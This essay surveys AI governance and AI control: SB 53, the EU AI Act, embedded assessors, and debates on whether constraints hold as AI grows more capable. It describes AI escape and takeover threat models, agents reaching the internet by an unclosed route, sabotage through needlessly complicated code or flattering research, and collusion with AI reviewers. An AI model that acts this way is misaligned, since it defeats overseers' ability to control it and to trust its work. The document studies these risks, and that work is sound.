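California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. According to Kwon and Casper, who compared the rules as they stood in January 2026, a large developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review these assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of them every quarter. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident puts anyone in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they raise concerns.

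The law leaves a company a lot of discretion. It doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear when some of the duties begin. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. The company also decides which changes to a model are important enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, then retrain it slightly every day in February and give it new tools, without making any single change it considers important. The 15-day limit is much shorter than the delay in the Medicare case, but the report would go to officials in California, not the government in Canberra.

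European law is less direct. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which seems to include internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not apply when a company uses AI to speed up its commercial development. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, presents arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages risks under the European and Californian rules, covers internal models only "in some cases".

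The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires the companies that sign it to report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. But they must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks only when they put it on the market. If a company keeps a model internal, officials mainly see a general description of its safety procedures, and they might first learn that the model exists from a report of an accident.

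These are mostly duties to assess and report, so a company can fulfil them and still carry on after a warning. Amodei wants US law to go further and let the government, under a defined procedure, block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this. He expects disputes over which risks are unacceptable, because the science of assessing them is immature, but he would rather officials decide than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

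### Assessors inside the company

An official who receives only summaries could learn more from independent experts who work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving such experts roughly the access an employee has to systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

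METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

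Such assessors could help most with judging alarms and checking repairs. They have less reason than the company's staff to hope that an alarm is false, and if they stay long enough they can see whether a fault comes back. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. It would also name a senior employee responsible for its response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board. If that failed, particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government.

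An assessor still cannot stop a training run. Karpf points out that bank examiners have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the bill, not whether the company should have stopped. An assessor can publish its findings. That may count for more now that Anthropic is publicly traded, because shareholders will want to know about a serious fault in its main product, even if some of them would rather the company carried on.

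## Whether constraints hold as AI grows more capable

The main argument against relying on constraint starts from the fact that embedded assessors, like monitors and security engineers, can only act on what they recognise. If a very capable AI has superhuman strategies, people can't block every route beforehand or notice every harmful plan in time. They need help from something about as capable as the AI they want to constrain, most obviously another AI, which may also be working against them. Bostrom's doubts about confining AI in a box were an early version of this argument.

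### Plans that people cannot foresee or recognise

People can fail to foresee a harmful plan and still recognise it when they see it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by a route that nobody had closed, but staff who saw the activity could tell that it was forbidden. Hardening fails against such a plan because it depends on foreseeing the route, but monitoring can still catch it. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* points out that if people could recognise every harmful plan an AI was able to make, the problem of superhuman strategies would disappear, though reviewers could still be too few or too slow. A plan that looks innocent throughout is much worse, because extra reviewers and faster alerts don't help against it.

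Great ability also doesn't guarantee that a winning plan exists. No AI can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because the game has too few moves. An AI that may only submit proofs to a small checking program is similarly limited. The argument that a capable enough AI will get around its constraints is much stronger for an AI that reads a company's messages, writes its code and talks to its staff, which is the kind of AI developers want.

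Carlsmith thinks that blocking every route open to a superintelligence would take both superhuman planning and superhuman reviewers, unless defenders had some large natural advantage. Cryptography gives them one, because a calculation that needs little computing power can protect a message from an attacker with vastly more. Defenders who rely on tired reviewers or shared software services have no comparable advantage.

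The claim that superhuman help would be untrustworthy is easier to challenge, because the help need not come from the same sort of system. Carlsmith suggests building up to superhuman help from AIs that are weaker, narrower or not agents, perhaps with people doing part of the work. A developer might use a reviewer it trusts to check a slightly more capable one, then use that one to check the next. But every step has to succeed, and if each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

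If the developer has to rely on reviewers it doesn't trust, the original problem returns, since a superintelligence might also have superhuman strategies for colluding with them. Carlsmith would be very sceptical of any safety plan that needs to close off a superintelligence's options, though he still thinks it worthwhile to make a rogue action less likely to succeed.

### A proof about harmful programs

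*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

Their proof builds on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. When this new program is given its own text, its behavior contradicts the procedure's answer, so any such procedure must be wrong about at least one program.

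No procedure can always recognise harmful programs. A program could run any harmless calculation and then do something terrible only if the calculation finishes. To judge whether such a program is harmful, the procedure would have to tell whether the calculation ever stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since it applies equally to ordinary programs, such as those that control washing machines. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every possible program. A developer doesn't need such a procedure, and can instead use a checker that returns "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know" and run only the programs labelled "harmless". The developer could also stop the calculation in the example after a million steps, so whether it would ever finish no longer matters.

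The Linux operating system applies a similar rule to small programs that users want to run inside its core. A checker must first establish that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs, but users accept this because they can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes.

A developer can't so easily rewrite a large language model. Nobody can prove much about what such a model will do once it has useful tools, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a checker to apply the definition. A strict checker would therefore reject the models that developers most want to use. The proof doesn't rule out using such a checker, but the developer would lose most of the models' value.

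### A limited period

Most supporters of constraint reply that it doesn't have to work forever. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which safeguards can prevent AIs from overpowering humanity, but the AIs are capable enough to greatly improve humanity's ability to deal with what comes next. Constraint would help keep AIs in that range while they did this work, and developers could rely on it less afterwards.

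Karnofsky described two phases of AI development to 80,000 Hours. In the first, AIs are roughly as capable as people, with different strengths and weaknesses. In the second, they are far more capable. He thinks fairly simple measures might be enough in the first phase, partly because many AIs may not want power and partly because those that do may see no way to get it. He says plenty of people would like to rule the world, but most of them settle for enjoying life and following the rules. If he were an AI being watched by three other AIs while somebody probed the inside of his brain, he says, he would feel that taking over was "pretty hopeless". He accepts that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence could get past all of these measures, but expects that it would have to be far above human level.

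AIs in the first phase would prepare for the second. They would work on alignment, and Karnofsky also wants them to document the risks well enough to persuade governments, develop ways for rivals to enforce agreements with each other, and build something like antivirus software against rogue AIs. He thinks this work could amount to millions of person-years within a few months.

That figure is more plausible than it sounds. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, an AI that never stops and works ten times as fast does about 22 person-years of work in six months, so about 46,000 copies would do a million. But copies cannot start work that depends on a result nobody has reached yet, so even a million person-years would advance any single line of reasoning no further than one person could in 22 years. Experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks.

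Both plans assume that such a period exists, that it lasts long enough, that people recognise it while they are in it, and that the AIs do honest and competent work.

Karnofsky has some evidence that there is a period when AI is capable enough to study but hasn't taken over the world. Older accounts of AI often included a chart with a bird, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein. It placed the last two so close together that AI would quickly pass both. Karnofsky thinks events have disproved the chart. He estimates that AI had passed the village idiot by about 2023, and that two and a half years later it was capable enough to study but hadn't taken over the world. By the end of 2026, that period had lasted more than three and a half years.

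This is good evidence against a sudden leap, but the sweet spot also requires AI to become useful enough before it becomes too dangerous. Carlsmith warns that AI's abilities will probably be lopsided. An AI could be brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at judging research. Developers would then face the danger before they got much of the help. The models of 2026 tend to be better at breaking into computers than at judging research.

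### When research and escape need the same skills

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, expect AI capable of the research needed to solve alignment to be dangerous already. They think alignment is about as hard as curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Nobody can list the steps of such a project beforehand, so the AI has to pursue a distant outcome and keep finding ways around unforeseen obstacles. If it has aims of its own, they argue, it will treat the safeguards as another obstacle.

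A plan to get research from a misaligned AI may depend partly on training the AI to do good research. This training needs results that people can check, such as a proof or an algorithm that meets a clear specification. Training works much less well for choosing what to study, because a choice may look reasonable for a long time before anyone learns that it was wrong.

The argument that constraints will hold also assumes that escape and sabotage are much harder for the AI than helping. Barnett and Gillen expect escape to be incredibly difficult, but perhaps not much harder than the research the AI is helping with. The scientific skill of working out how a complicated system behaves from indirect evidence also helps with finding a way out. Sabotage is easier than either escape or research. An AI could encourage a researcher's pet theory or write needlessly complicated code, and the lack of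 results would look like an ordinary dead end.

They concede that monitoring hinders escape much more than it hinders honest research, and that a clear view of the AI's thinking would remove much of the difficulty. They suspect the real disagreement is over how intelligent and general an AI must be to do the work. If alignment requires one goal-driven system to run something like the Manhattan Project, they are probably right to expect trouble. But if people can break much of the work into smaller jobs with checkable results, weaker AIs could do a large part of it.

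Barnett and Gillen's example of AI that transforms research is a 30-fold speed-up, which would mean AI doing about 97% of the work. The AI of late 2026 helps much less. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

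AI seems to have become substantially helpful before it became able to overpower its developers. This contradicts the most pessimistic view, that any AI capable enough to be useful is also dangerous. It doesn't show that AI this weak can finish the alignment research in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that constraints won't hold as AI grows more capable. They think that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to solve alignment, and that one strong enough to solve it is too dangerous to trust with the job. They also emphasise that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with the first AI able to kill everyone. Before then, developers can test their safeguards only on AIs without that ability. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after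 launch.

This should worry developers less if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because most of what they learned from the last one should still apply. They learned a good deal about sandboxes, monitors and slow responses from the incidents of 2026, which did far less harm than a takeover would. But a patient AI would cause no such incidents until it could take over, so developers would learn mainly from impatient ones. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should stop trying to build superintelligence, which would make the quality of the safeguards much less important.

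Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute raises a concern that applies even if people and AI never come into conflict. In a paper summarised by Import AI (2025), he argues that AI absorbs power from people as it becomes more capable and independent, whereas a tool gives them power. This poses a difficulty for the limited-period plan, under which AIs do more and more of the work that keeps people in charge.

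### Bad research that looks good

An AI can also fail its developers without scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) criticises AI control, which is research on constraining AIs that may be scheming. He thinks it is sensible to estimate a 2% to 20% chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but that most of the danger comes from alignment research that looks fine and is wrong.

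In his story, a company asks its AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks good only at first glance. Nobody can test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and the staff have only worked on weaker systems. They believe the problem is solved, let the AI improve itself, and discover the mistake too late or never.

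The usual checks may not protect the team. A sycophantic AI may argue that the team's favourite idea will work. If the team asks it to look for flaws in its own proposal, it may give a reassuring answer with a subtle flaw, since convincing a particular group of researchers is easier than solving the problem. Even if someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, its honest answers can still be wrong.

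Using extra AI labour to write more proposals does little to raise the share of accepted proposals that would work. Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals, of which five would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Only about 19% of the accepted proposals would work. If ten times as many copies write 1,000 proposals of the same quality, the share is still about 19%. If reviewers instead accept only 2% of the bad ones, it rises to about 70%. A million person-years of AI research would therefore be worth much more if a good share of it went into better ways of checking research.

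Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Wentworth had described the limits of AI control fairly, but hadn't shown that AI control deserved less than about a fifth of all safety research. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to stop early scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had really argued about the point they disagreed on. Wentworth expects scheming in early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

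The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether constraints hold as AI grows more capable, because nobody has established that the agents involved were scheming. There is better evidence about the quality of research done by AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

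The model's poor evaluations support Wentworth's low opinion of AI work that nobody can check automatically. But METR's researchers could see that the evaluations were poor, so nobody was in danger of relying on them. The risk Wentworth describes would be greater with a somewhat better model, whose evaluations could convince the researchers while still measuring the wrong thing.

Constraints do little about this kind of failure, because the AI is breaking no rule. The two problems overlap when an AI deliberately does poor work, since better methods of checking research would expose some sabotage along with honest mistakes. Karnofsky is more hopeful about checking because, he says, much safety work now has measurable results. That is true of a sandbox or a monitor, but much less true of a plan for aligning a system that does not yet exist.

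### Odds for an imaginary company

Two forecasters estimated the chance that Magma, the careful company in Karnofsky's thought experiment, would avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. One estimated 25% and said that after a few months of full-time thought, the estimate might end up anywhere from 10% to 50%. The other estimated 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%.

The more pessimistic forecaster was over 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI whose values people could trust with the whole future. The forecaster put the chance of getting one at 25%, divided among four ways it could happen. An unforeseen theoretical insight accounted for 10 percentage points. A better theory of how agents work, a makeshift method that turned out to be good enough, and a way to find and redirect an AI's goals inside the model accounted for 5 points each. The forecaster expected Magma to extend the period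 of low risk by a few years at most.

The other forecaster assumed that an AI only had to do what its developers intended, and estimated a 10–60% chance that it would do so without months of special effort. If it did not, the forecaster put Magma's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 50–90% with useful AI assistants and 10% without them, and thought Magma was equally likely to have them or not.

Much of the gap between 25% and 56% comes from the two forecasters' disagreement about what counts as solving the problem, which better safeguards would not settle. But both expected help from AI to make a large difference, so constraining the AI could considerably improve Magma's odds by making that help safe to use.

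The scenario is also more favorable than reality. It gives Magma a lead of at least six months, and according to Amodei, the leading US companies rarely have one that long. Without that lead, the pessimistic forecaster might have given a much lower estimate.

### What AI could do by November 2026

METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

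It is easy to read too much into these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that fails half the time is also not dependable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

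An AI is easier to constrain when it succeeds only some of the time. People can throw away a failed programming attempt and ask the model to try again, but a model that fails at an escape may expose itself and lose its chance. An AI that succeeds half the time can therefore be very useful for work that people can check, while still having good reason not to attempt a rogue plan. This protection weakens as models become more reliable, and it does not apply to work whose failures nobody notices.

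These abilities have become harder to measure, so people are less likely to recognise when the useful period is ending. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But that estimate's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her first guess, but the tasks had changed, so even Cotra, an expert who works at METR, might still not know whether that guess was too cautious.

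### How long the period might last

If the trend continues from 27 hours, public models would reach longer tasks at about these dates.

| Task a model completes half the time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The pace matters more here than the starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster pace, an error that large would shift the dates by only about four months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Naam's gap is larger. If horizons for real work stayed 33 times shorter than the extrapolated figures, they would lag by about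 18 months, and he thinks the gap is growing.

None of these dates shows when an AI could overpower its developers, which also depends on its skill at hacking and persuasion, how many copies it could run and the defences around it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave estimates as a private citizen in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

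The same month, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI systems with goals of their own would take over within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and they are hard to reconcile with Naam's evidence from inside the companies. But a developer that took the figures seriously could not plan on having a decade. If the chance of superintelligence arriving stayed at one in three every year, which Christiano does not claim, it would have an even chance of arriving within about 20 months.

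He also doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. As he describes it, the hope is that AIs will work out how people can do this while the AIs are rapidly improving, which is the limited-period plan with very little time to carry it out.

How much safety work fits into the period depends on what AI speeds up. Suppose that getting from today's models to uncontrollable ones would take four years without AI's help, and that AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, so the period lasts two years. If AI makes safety research one and a half times as fast, those two years yield three years' worth of safety work, less than the four years' worth people would have done without AI. If it makes safety research three times as fast, they yield six years' worth. The METR results point towards the worse case, because AI is strongest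 where a computer can check the answer. Much capabilities research is like that, while some of the research on aligning a superintelligence depends on judgement.

Developers could improve the ratio by giving safety researchers a larger share of their computing power, or lengthen the period by slowing down. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). His reason is that a company cannot gain time by holding back a dangerous model if someone else can steal it and carry on.
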